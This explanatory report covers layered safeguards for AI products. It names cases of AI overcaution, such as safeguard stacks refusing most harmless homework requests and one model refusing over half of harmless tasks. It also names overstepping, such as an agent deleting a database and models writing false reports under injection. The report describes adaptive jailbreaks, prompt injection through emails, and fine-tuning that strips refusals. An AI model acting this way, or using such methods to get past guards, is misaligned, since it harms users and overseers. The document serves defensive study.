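A component test measures a new layer's miss rate on all harmful cases, most of which the other layers already stop. The tutor company would learn more by collecting the harmful messages that get past its existing safeguards and testing each candidate filter on those.

A layer that fails on different cases from the others may still catch too few to be useful. The rule layer missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud accounts and similar systems, which the standard rules weren't written for. Even if its misses there were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of what the judge missed. The rule layer's overall results may also be inflated, because its developers tuned it on one of the three collections and added rules after finding gaps with another.

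The actions in Yang's study were fixed in advance, and nobody was trying to get past the checks. The results therefore describe how often the layers missed the same actions in that set. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the judges to stop it.

### When an attacker adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. The safeguards included a guard model, two detectors that read the model's activations, and a system prompt that encourages refusals. Automated attackers then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting their prompts to the safeguards they faced.

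When an attacker can change the prompt, "do the layers fail together?" could mean three different things:

- **Shared vulnerability:** the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each safeguard. Do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- **Shared misses:** both safeguards receive the same prompt. Do they both miss it?
- **Stack failure:** the attacker works against all the layers at once. How often does the complete system give a harmful answer?

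The correlation formula predicts joint misses only when both safeguards receive the same prompt. Suppose an attacker can get a forbidden question past the tutor's input filter with one wording and past a second filter with another. Both filters are vulnerable to the same question, but if each catches the wording designed for the other, neither wording is a joint miss. The attacker needs a single wording that gets past both, and neither earlier result shows whether one exists. A layer can also change the text that later layers receive, so those layers may behave differently in the complete system than they do alone.

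Leaving out the guard model, the results for pairs of safeguards around Vicuna were no more alike than those of repeated attacks on Vicuna with no added safeguards. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the unprotected model, the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. Differences in how easily Vicuna answers each request accounted for about 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

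The shared misses were also misleading because some of the safeguards had hardly acted. On 800 prompts from the attackers, two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked anything, so every prompt reached Vicuna. Two others had blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. A tester who looked only at the correlations might have concluded that the safeguards had the same blind spots. Running the prompts through the unprotected model as well makes this mistake easy to spot.

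Alotaibi and Ahmed compared how often the complete system failed with a prediction based on attacks against each safeguard separately. Without the guard model, 47.3% of requests had succeeded against all six remaining safeguards when each was attacked separately, but 57.3% succeeded when the attacker faced all six at once. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and each pair failed 7 to 9 percentage points more often than predicted.

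They attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers, but luck could explain much of the gap for the pairs, because an attack that succeeds on one run can fail on the next. The attack succeeded against unprotected Vicuna 74% of the time. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the formula implies that about 67% of requests would succeed in both of two runs. Requiring two successes therefore lowers the rate by about 7 percentage points even when there are no safeguards to interact.

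Harmless requests, which involve no attacker, provide better evidence that the layers interact. When the layers were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused in at least one test. The complete seven-layer system refused 83, including 23 that had been answered in every single-layer test. Vicuna refused 8 without any added safeguards. If the tutor company tested its layers separately and combined the results, it could underestimate how often the tutor would refuse to help children with ordinary homework.

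### The same guard against a different attacker

The guard model was the only safeguard that greatly reduced the success of the main attack. That attack, which tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, succeeded 74% of the time against unprotected Vicuna but only 3% of the time with the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a different kind of attacker, which succeeded 19% of the time with the guard despite trying a median of only 24 prompts.

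The guard may have added very little protection against the lighter attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of the attack's attempts failed with the guard in place, but about 78% failed with no safeguard. These figures come from separate searches, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the guard's effect. Still, a company that had seen only the 3% would have badly overestimated the guard's protection.

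This problem is harder than the one Knight and Leveson studied. Their test inputs were randomly generated, so hard ones appeared only by chance, whereas an attacker can search for hard inputs and send only those. A guard's miss rate and its correlation with another layer therefore depend on the attacker and the model behind the guard, and are not fixed properties of the guard itself.

Both base models in the study date from 2023 and are small, with about seven billion parameters. They are far weaker than the models a new product would use in December 2026. The study also covers only single-message attacks. Its distinction between the three kinds of failure applies to any model, but its percentages may differ for other models.

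Testing a stronger model this way may be difficult, because the better the layers are, the more attacks a tester needs to find out whether they fail together. Attacks on unprotected Llama 2 succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the correlations between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. With so few successes, Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't tell whether the results for any two safeguards were more alike than the results of repeated attacks on the unprotected model.

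### An event that disables every layer

Hard cases make joint failures more likely, and a single fault can also disable several layers at once. Suppose an update to the tutor's software sometimes sends all of its filters an empty text in place of the child's message. Every filter, however good, approves the empty text. If this happens to one harmful message in 200, adding more filters cannot bring the joint miss rate below 0.5%.

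Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula for this situation. Suppose γ (gamma) is the probability of an event that disables every layer, and that the layers otherwise fail independently with miss rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. Then

**joint miss rate = γ + (1 − γ) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ**

If γ is only an upper limit on the probability of such an event, the formula gives an upper limit on the joint miss rate. With γ at 0.5% and layers that each miss 10%, the results are:

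| Number of layers | Multiplication alone | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.45% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% |

The third layer is still worth having, but the fourth and fifth make almost no difference. Improving the individual filters wouldn't help much either. If the tutor company wanted a joint miss rate of 0.1%, it would have to fix the software fault or add a safeguard that the fault doesn't affect. The base model's refusal training might be such a safeguard, since the model would still receive the child's real message.

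Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an extreme case with two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. If one operating environment in ten makes every such pump fail, and no pump fails anywhere else, both pumps fail together 10% of the time, as often as one pump alone. For hardware, engineers use a *beta factor*, the probability that a failure in one component comes with failures in the others from the same cause. The available estimates Littlewood cites ranged from 0.07 to 0.4. If the tutor's filters had similar beta factors and each missed 10%, shared causes alone would produce a joint miss rate of 0.7% to 4%.

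Nobody can calculate γ from the layers' separate test results. The company would have to look for things that several layers depend on, such as a server, a written policy or the software that passes them text. It could then break each one deliberately and see which safeguards still work. This would find the empty-text fault quickly, but it couldn't give a probability for faults that nobody had thought of.

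### A guard from the base model's own family

Several layers can also share a base model. A company whose product runs on a Llama model might choose Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning a Llama model. Anthropic's guard models are likewise versions of Claude.

Such a guard may miss the same requests as the base model because the two may have learned from much of the same text. Both could be weak in the same language or unfamiliar with the same new drug. Eslamimehr states that layers with the same base models or training data fail together, but does not measure how much they do.

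The layers might also fail on different cases, because the base model has to follow a user's instructions while deciding whether to refuse, whereas a guard only has to classify the text. A long conversation might persuade the tutor's model to answer a question that it would recognise as dangerous if asked to classify it. A guard made from the same model could then catch the request, because the base model's mistake didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

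Wang and colleagues' jailbreak figures allow a rough check on one such pair. Llama Guard let through 70.4% of attacks, and Llama 3 without a guard gave harmful answers to 23.7%. If these failures had been independent, about 16.7% of attacks would have produced harmful answers with both in place. The measured figure was 22.7%, so the attacks that Llama Guard stopped were mostly ones that Llama 3 would have refused anyway.

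That doesn't show that the shared family caused the overlap, because the other three input filters in the same comparison also did worse than multiplication predicts. GuardReasoner, for example, reduced harmful answers only to 13.5%, while the prediction was about 6.6%. Some of the nine sets of attacks were probably harder than others for both the guards and the model.

Yang's results suggest that buying a guard from another company may not help much. Pairs of Claude judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.3 equivalent layers, while pairs that combined a DeepSeek judge with one from another company were worth between 1.3 and 1.4. Yang concludes that using different companies had no clear advantage. But the judges in each pair did the same job, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about a guard and the model it protects. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the shared base model to explain why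 safeguards fail together, but they didn't vary the model in a way that could isolate its effect.

A direct test would use two base models from different families and a guard made from each. The tester would send the same harmful messages to both models and both guards, and record which messages each guard missed and which each model answered. If family matters, the messages a guard missed should overlap more with those its own family's model answered than with those the other model answered. Comparing all four guard-model pairs would help separate this effect from the difficulty of the messages.

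The tutor company can choose a guard without settling the general question. It can run each candidate on a set of harmful messages, send the messages the guard misses to the tutor's base model, and count the harmful answers. Suppose guard A misses 8% of the messages and the model answers half of those, while guard B misses 12% and the model answers a tenth of those. The joint miss rate is 4% with guard A and 1.2% with guard B, so guard B is the better choice for this model even though it misses more messages.

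## Limits that hold whatever the model does

How often a filter misses harm depends on the text it receives, which depends partly on the base model. The case for separate assessment is much stronger for a deterministic limit, because someone can read the software that enforces it and work out the worst that could happen with any model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the system around it.

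### A refund assistant with a cap

Suppose an online shop with 1,000 customers lets an AI assistant pay refunds. The model can't move money itself. It can only produce a request with a customer number and an amount, and the shop's payment code decides whether to pay. The code keeps a running total *s* of what each customer has received that day, and follows two rules:

1. At midnight, set *s* to zero.
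2. Pay a requested amount *a* only if *a* is positive and *s* + *a* is at most €50. Then add *a* to *s*.

The total starts below the cap, and no payment can take it above the cap, so no customer ever receives more than €50 in a day. It follows that

**daily loss ≤ 1,000 × €50 = €50,000**

This argument doesn't depend on the model. It would hold even if the requests were random or came from a thief, so the shop can check the cap once and keep the result when it changes models. Other permissions work the same way. For example, an AI agent once deleted a company's database, which read-only access would have prevented.

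The bound is loose. On most days the shop would lose far less than €50,000, and how much less does depend on the model. If the shop couldn't survive a loss of that size, it could add a second cap of €2,000 on all refunds in a day. Honest customers would then have to wait for their refunds whenever the assistant reached the daily cap.

The running total matters because, if the code only checked that each payment was at most €50, the assistant could pay the same customer a hundred times. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time, not on single actions. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a checker that keeps such totals for a whole session and tests each action against them, without using a model.

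Similar guarantees are possible for more complicated rules. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, use the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent, with a budget of €2,000 including fees. With every action, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the program only has to check it, which is easy. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's limits hold for every agent, including one that is trying to break them, provided that the checking software works and the descriptions of the tools are accurate.

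### What the bound leaves out

The shop's cap limits how much money it can lose through refunds. It doesn't prevent several other problems:

- The assistant can insult a customer or invent a returns policy without requesting any payment.
- It can pay €50 to someone whose parcel arrived safely, or refuse a customer who is owed €30. A cap sets a maximum but no minimum.
- If it has permission to email customers, it can send one customer's address to another. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that permission to send email leaves this kind of leak open, because the email itself can look perfectly ordinary.
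- The code may not do what the two rules say. If the programmer forgot to require a positive amount, a refund of −€40 would lower the running total and make room for more. If two requests arrived at the same moment, the code might compare both with the same old total and pay both.

Errors in the code are common enough to matter. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026) wrote four versions of a program that approves or blocks an agent's actions and tested them on 33 harmful requests. A simple list of allowed tools let through 27, basic checks on the details of each request let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. The strictest version, which allowed only what the user's task needed, let through 1.

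They then attacked two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with each version in place. The basic and careful checks now did about equally well. With the smaller model, attacks succeeded 10% of the time against the basic checks and 9% against the careful ones. With the larger model, the rates were 21% and 22%. These models didn't vary the form of their requests, so they never exposed the weaknesses in the basic checks. For a deterministic limit, a component test with deliberately awkward requests can therefore be more demanding than an end-to-end test.

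Even with the strictest version, the model made some difference. The smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. All the successes came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false report about a pressure reading and both models had permission to write reports. The percentages imply that the larger model wrote the false report in all 12 runs of that task, and the smaller one in 2.

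### Promises that depend on conditions

Engineers use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to keep track of what each part of a system needs from the others. A *contract* for a component has two parts, an assumption *A* about its surroundings and a guarantee *G* about what it does. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a component meets its contract if

***A* ⇒ *G***

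This means *G* holds whenever *A* does. If *A* is false, the component can do anything without breaking the contract. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about what an agent may refund, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent respects it, the assumption has failed but the agent has kept its guarantee.

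To combine two contracts, someone has to *discharge* each assumption, which means showing that it is true. One component's guarantee can do this for the next:

***A*₁ ⇒ *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂ ⇒ *G*₂**

If *A*₁ holds and every step is sound, both guarantees hold. *CONTINUITY* (2026) requires that when controls on AI agents are connected in a chain, every guarantee a control needs must come from an earlier control or from the trusted starting point.

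Promises that depend on each other don't meet this condition. Suppose a provider promises that its model is safe in products with good filters, and the tutor company promises that its filter is good enough for a safe model. Both promises could be true even if the model were unsafe and the filter useless.

A contract for the tutor's output filter might guarantee that at most 1 in 10,000 answers shown to children is harmful. This figure is invented.

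| Assumption | Does it concern the base model? |
|---|---|
| Every answer goes through the filter, and the software withholds any answer that the filter flags | No |
| The filter receives the whole answer, in the same form as in its test | No |
| The guard model, threshold and policy are the ones the company tested | No |
| Answers are in English and no longer than the test answers | Yes, unless the software blocks all others |
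| At most 20 in 10,000 drafts are harmful | Yes |
| The harmful drafts resemble those in the test, where the filter missed 5% | Yes |

With 20 harmful drafts and a miss rate of 5%, one harmful answer gets through. The company can confirm the first three assumptions by inspecting its own software and settings. It can make the fourth true for any model by adding a deterministic limit. To confirm the last two, it must run the base model with the tutor's prompt and realistic questions, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

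The last assumption is needed because the filter's miss rate can differ between models. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems that contain machine learning, likewise defines the probability that a system meets a contract only for a given distribution of behaviour.

The company could avoid all assumptions about the model by promising less, for instance only that no answer flagged by the filter reaches a child. That guarantee needs just the first assumption, but a parent still wouldn't know how much harm the filter misses. The refund cap is unusual because it gives a useful guarantee without any assumption about the model.

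### How makers of cars and medical devices use bought-in parts

Other industries also build products from parts that someone else designed. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, lets a supplier develop a *safety element out of context*, a part not designed for one particular vehicle. In something close to an assume-guarantee contract, the supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and what safety requirements the part has to meet. The carmaker must check that these assumptions hold in the actual car. If they don't, someone has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

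Analysing the safety of a part for every possible use can be difficult even when the part is simple. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe an electric motor that one of them advised on. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors for the rear wheels only. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one real design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its provider has little hope of covering them all.

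IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has rules for *software of unknown provenance*. This includes general-purpose software not developed for medical devices, which would describe most language models. The device maker has to state what it needs the software to do, record the exact version, review the published list of known faults, and assess the effects of updates. When assessing how dangerous a failure could be, the maker must assume that the software will fail, but can take account of safeguards outside it. A refund cap fits this approach well because it limits the loss even if the model always fails.

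The other requirements are harder to meet with a language model. An ordinary software library may have a list of numbered bugs, and a device maker can check whether each one affects its product. A model provider's published test results show how often the model fails on certain kinds of request, but not which of a child's messages will cause a failure.

There is also no complete specification of how a language model should respond to every possible message, so nobody can list all the ways it could go wrong. In HAZOP, a common method for identifying hazards, engineers consider what would happen if, say, a flow in a chemical plant were missing, too large or of the wrong substance. McDermid and colleagues point out that this works because an ordinary system's narrow purpose makes it clear what counts as a deviation. They consider it an open research question how to do the same for general-purpose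 models. The tutor company can write requirements for its own product, such as "explain hazards without giving directions", but it can test them only on a sample of messages.

Many industries also use safety cases, the structured arguments that the UK AI Security Institute has adapted for AI safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case concerns a particular application in a particular environment, and covers the whole system and its components. Its writers start it early in development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use.

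Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely mostly on tests at release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. This criticism is a particular problem for the tutor company, which can document its own decisions but has seen few of the provider's.

Researchers disagree about how far a safety case can be divided. McDermid and colleagues propose building one from modules, with separate arguments for the general-purpose model and the system around it. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for stages such as a model's early training, because the stages affect each other. The tutor company could reasonably use a module from its provider if the provider stated the module's assumptions and the company checked them in the finished tutor. All three practices assign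 this kind of checking to the integrator, so a supplier's test of a filter would never be enough by itself.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will process, such as an email or a web page. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits what such text can do, even if the model would obey it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its main parts. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to open a customer's email and refund the amount on the receipt:

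1. A planning model receives only the employee's request. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the amount and requests the refund.
2. A second model, which has no access to any tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it, and it can check these labels against security policies before each action.

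An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the email. But it might make the second model return €500 instead of €30. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the models fixes which actions can run and in what order, but doesn't protect the data passed to them. The refund cap would limit the damage in this example.

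Aljumaily and colleagues cite the original result, in which CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the cost with newer models. They adapted AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks for teams of agents, in which one agent gives instructions to the others, and tested both CaMeL and their own successor, multi-CaMeL. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

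| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of these harmless tasks. On the 45 it didn't refuse, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version. Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its whole program before it knew what the data would contain.

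Averaged over five models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. The protection was therefore almost the same for every model, but the loss of usefulness varied. A company that adopted multi-CaMeL could rely on its central guarantee after changing models, but it would need to test again whether the product was still useful. It might also question whether the added protection justified the loss of usefulness, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL and lost about 21 points of usefulness with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested in a large competition.

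Agents that are each secure can be insecure as a team, as the few successful attacks against CaMeL show. Each agent was secure if its instructions came from a trusted source, but nobody had ensured that they did. The agent in charge sometimes copied text from a web page or database into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the attacker's words as a legitimate request. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending such text separately from the instructions.

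These tests left out CaMeL's optional security policies, which can greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that with the policies on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs of banking tasks with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off. They also found ways for private information to get past CaMeL's labels, so even carefully designed enforcement software can have gaps. Their own design has a computer-checked proof that its labels work. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

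A different design suggests that such limits need not reduce an agent's performance much. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its actions as code, and a compiler rejects any code that could leak secret data. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets appeared in the agent's output. Without this protection, secrets stayed out of the output in 98.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% with MiniMax M2.5. Writing actions as code raised scores on a customer service test by 0.8 to 3.7 points and lowered MiniMax's score on a programming test by 1.6 points. The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers, leaks through the timing of actions, or outside programs that the agent starts.

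### Harms that consist only of words

A school might object that these limits do little to make a homework tutor safer, because the tutor pays no refunds and has few tools. It could still teach a child false chemistry, humiliate her or encourage her to starve herself, and permission settings cannot separate kind sentences from cruel ones. Most of the harm a chatbot can do comes from what it says.

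One reply is to have somebody judge the words and have software enforce the judgement. In the travel contract, Ciliberto and colleagues let the two parties appoint an "expert" for questions that no formula can answer, such as whether a hotel is good enough. The expert can be a language model with a fixed prompt. The software guarantees that the agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, but not that the ratings are right. A tutor that showed only answers approved by a guard model would have the same weakness, and the company would again need the filter contract's assumptions about the base model.

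A human judge doesn't remove the problem either. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests and an agent can make 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a hostile agent with reviewers who start out about that accurate but grow less careful as requests pile up. With no other limits, the agent always did something severe. When the software allowed only one approval request per session, it succeeded 17% of the time. The reviewers were simulated, so the exact figures mean little, but the result shows how a deterministic limit can make an unreliable judge more useful.

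A company can sometimes turn a question about words into a question about permissions by restricting what the application can display. The tutor's software could respond to any question that mentions bleach with a paragraph approved by a chemistry teacher instead of the model's answer. The company could then check every possible response to those questions before a child sees one. But the child couldn't get an answer to a follow-up question about bleach, and a question that described bleach without naming it would still go to the model. The company might accept these limits for household chemicals, but not for feedback on an essay, where the child needs comments on her own writing.

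## Which upstream safeguards reach the application, and what fine-tuning removes

Permissions can't stop the homework tutor from saying something cruel or dangerous, so to prevent that, the tutor company depends partly on what its provider has done to make the model behave well. But only some of a provider's safeguards reach products that other companies build, and further training can weaken the ones that do.

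### Where the provider's safeguards are

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company prepared Claude for that year's US midterm elections. A developer who builds on Claude inherits only some of these measures, depending on where each one is implemented.

Some upstream safeguards are trained into the model's weights. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, and every application that uses the model gets the effects of that training. Safeguards in the weights are the only ones that come with a downloaded open-weight model.

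Other safeguards run on the provider's servers. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for signs of misuse, such as deceptive campaigns, and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Such monitoring does reach outside developers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, report that OpenAI warned them by email that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly their safety test, which included ten requests to promote political beliefs.

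The rest exist only in the provider's own app. On claude.ai, a system prompt adds explicit instructions on political neutrality, and a banner directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. A developer who uses the API has to write their own prompt and build their own banner.

Web search depends on both the model and the product. Claude needs it for facts more recent than its training data, such as the names of candidates. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched for 92% and 95% of more than 600 test questions about the midterms, but this only helps users of products that have search switched on.

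A developer needs to know which of these safeguards were active when the provider ran its tests. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its models could run an influence campaign on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks when the safeguards were removed. A product with only some of those safeguards could fall anywhere between the two results.

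### The dispute over election answers

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and the organisers of a chatbot test disagreed about this. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Mistakes in 5.9% of the answers could cause someone relying on them to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

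*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the US broadcaster NPR, reports Anthropic's reply to a nonprofit's test. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web.

If the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. That is plausible for the banner, which appears beside an answer and doesn't correct it, but would be more surprising for web search, which should prevent outdated deadlines. "Comparable" is vague, though. A better check would send the same questions to the same model version through both interfaces on the same day and count the errors in each.

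Even if Anthropic's reply is right, it isn't reassuring for anyone building on Claude. A company that makes a voting guide would use the developer interface, so its customers would get Claude with some safeguards inactive. The high error rate might not represent claude.ai, but it would still be a reasonable warning about that guide, at least until its maker adds search and links to official sources.

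AI companies had given a similar reply in 2024, when the news organisation Proof News asked five models voting questions through developer interfaces and got many inaccurate answers. According to its report, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that its public product, Meta AI, mostly directed people to official sources. When Proof News asked how developers should handle election questions, Meta pointed to its guides, including one that doesn't mention elections. Developers therefore got neither Meta AI's safeguard nor specific advice on how to build their own.

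Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a second round of testing, with six questions for each of four consumer apps. Meta AI and Google's Gemini sent people to other sources, as their makers had said they would. ChatGPT and Claude never suggested the voting websites that their makers had promised, and Anthropic blamed bugs for the delay. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did answer some questions better than the API versions had. But the rounds were weeks apart, and OpenAI's API had run GPT-4 while its app ran GPT-3.5, so the interface may not explain the improvement.

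### Training on harmless data

A developer who doesn't modify the model at least keeps the safeguards in its weights, but fine-tuning puts those at risk too. Suppose the tutor company fine-tunes its model on exchanges with good teachers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes almost the same product, a hypothetical chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original model's safety too much and takes no precautions of its own. Much of the later research on the problem builds on the paper's experiments.

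The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's rules prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

The training data was harmless. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions about images. Each model went through the data once:

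| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the rise. Training on deliberately harmful data raised the rate far more, to at least 80% for both models.

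Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals more on some topics than others, particularly malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A company that retested its model mainly on other topics could easily underestimate the problem.

Both of these models are now old. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made during training), and then gave every version 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled.

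But the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same data and settings fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the tutor company ran two training methods once each and one scored nine points better, it couldn't tell whether the method or the seed caused the difference.

Safety results also depend on how answers are scored. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a string of abuse and a fine-tuned Llama model produced a harmless sentence about the economy, but the benchmark counted both as failures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the model that scores the answers. It argues for measuring a model's skill at its task alongside its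 safety. One good reason to do so, given by Fraser and colleagues, is that a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

They also found an encouraging exception: GPT-4o-mini became safer on average when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service. According to the service's log, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes testing the new model against its usage policies before enabling it. OpenAI may have taken other steps that customers can't observe. A developer who buys fine-tuning from a provider may therefore inherit a safeguard that doesn't come with downloaded weights. Even so, the version trained on Dolly occasionally produced threats and crude abuse that the original model hadn't.

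*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from much less data. Models that had answered almost none of the harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a company that checked only its model's performance on its intended task might not notice that the safeguards had weakened.

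Most developers probably shouldn't expect a fall that large. In the model that Guo and colleagues examined most closely, the refusals came from a separate round of safety training on a research dataset, which may be easier to undo than a leading company's training. Most of these experiments used small open models or old hosted ones, so they provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The tutor's data might also do less harm than Alpaca, since many of the teachers' answers decline to give a full solution, but the company would have to test that.

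### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. An answer that begins with "I" often continues "can't help with that", while one that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help. So whether a model refuses may depend heavily on the first few tokens.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use this to measure how close a model is to refusing a harmful request:

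**safety score = rating of "I" − rating of "Sure"**

The ratings are the raw numbers (*logits*) that the model gives each token as the start of its answer. The score is the rating for "I" minus the rating for "Sure", and *e* raised to the power of the score is the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In an invented example, a model with a score of 3 is about 20 times as likely to begin with "I" as with "Sure". If fine-tuning lowers the score to −2, the model becomes about 7 times as likely to begin with "Sure" as with "I", even if it has learned nothing new about the subject.

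Harmless data could easily cause a shift like this. Collections such as Alpaca contain no examples of refusing harmful requests, so the model is repeatedly trained to start helping and never to decline. Fraser and colleagues found that training did much less damage when they replaced the answers in the training data with ones the model itself had written. This result fits this explanation and suggests that the main cause is new content or a new style of answer, rather than training itself.

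Guo and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network, which processes text in a series of layers. They argue that a fine-tuned model's internal activity still registers that a request is harmful, but the last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. They describe this as broken *routing*, and support it with three kinds of evidence:

- They translated the activity at each layer into token ratings. After fine-tuning, the ratings for refusal still rose from layer to layer, but the ratings for compliance rose earlier and ended higher.
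- They copied the activity at one layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, and the reverse, while both processed the same request. Copying the last layer had the largest effect on whether the answer started as a refusal.
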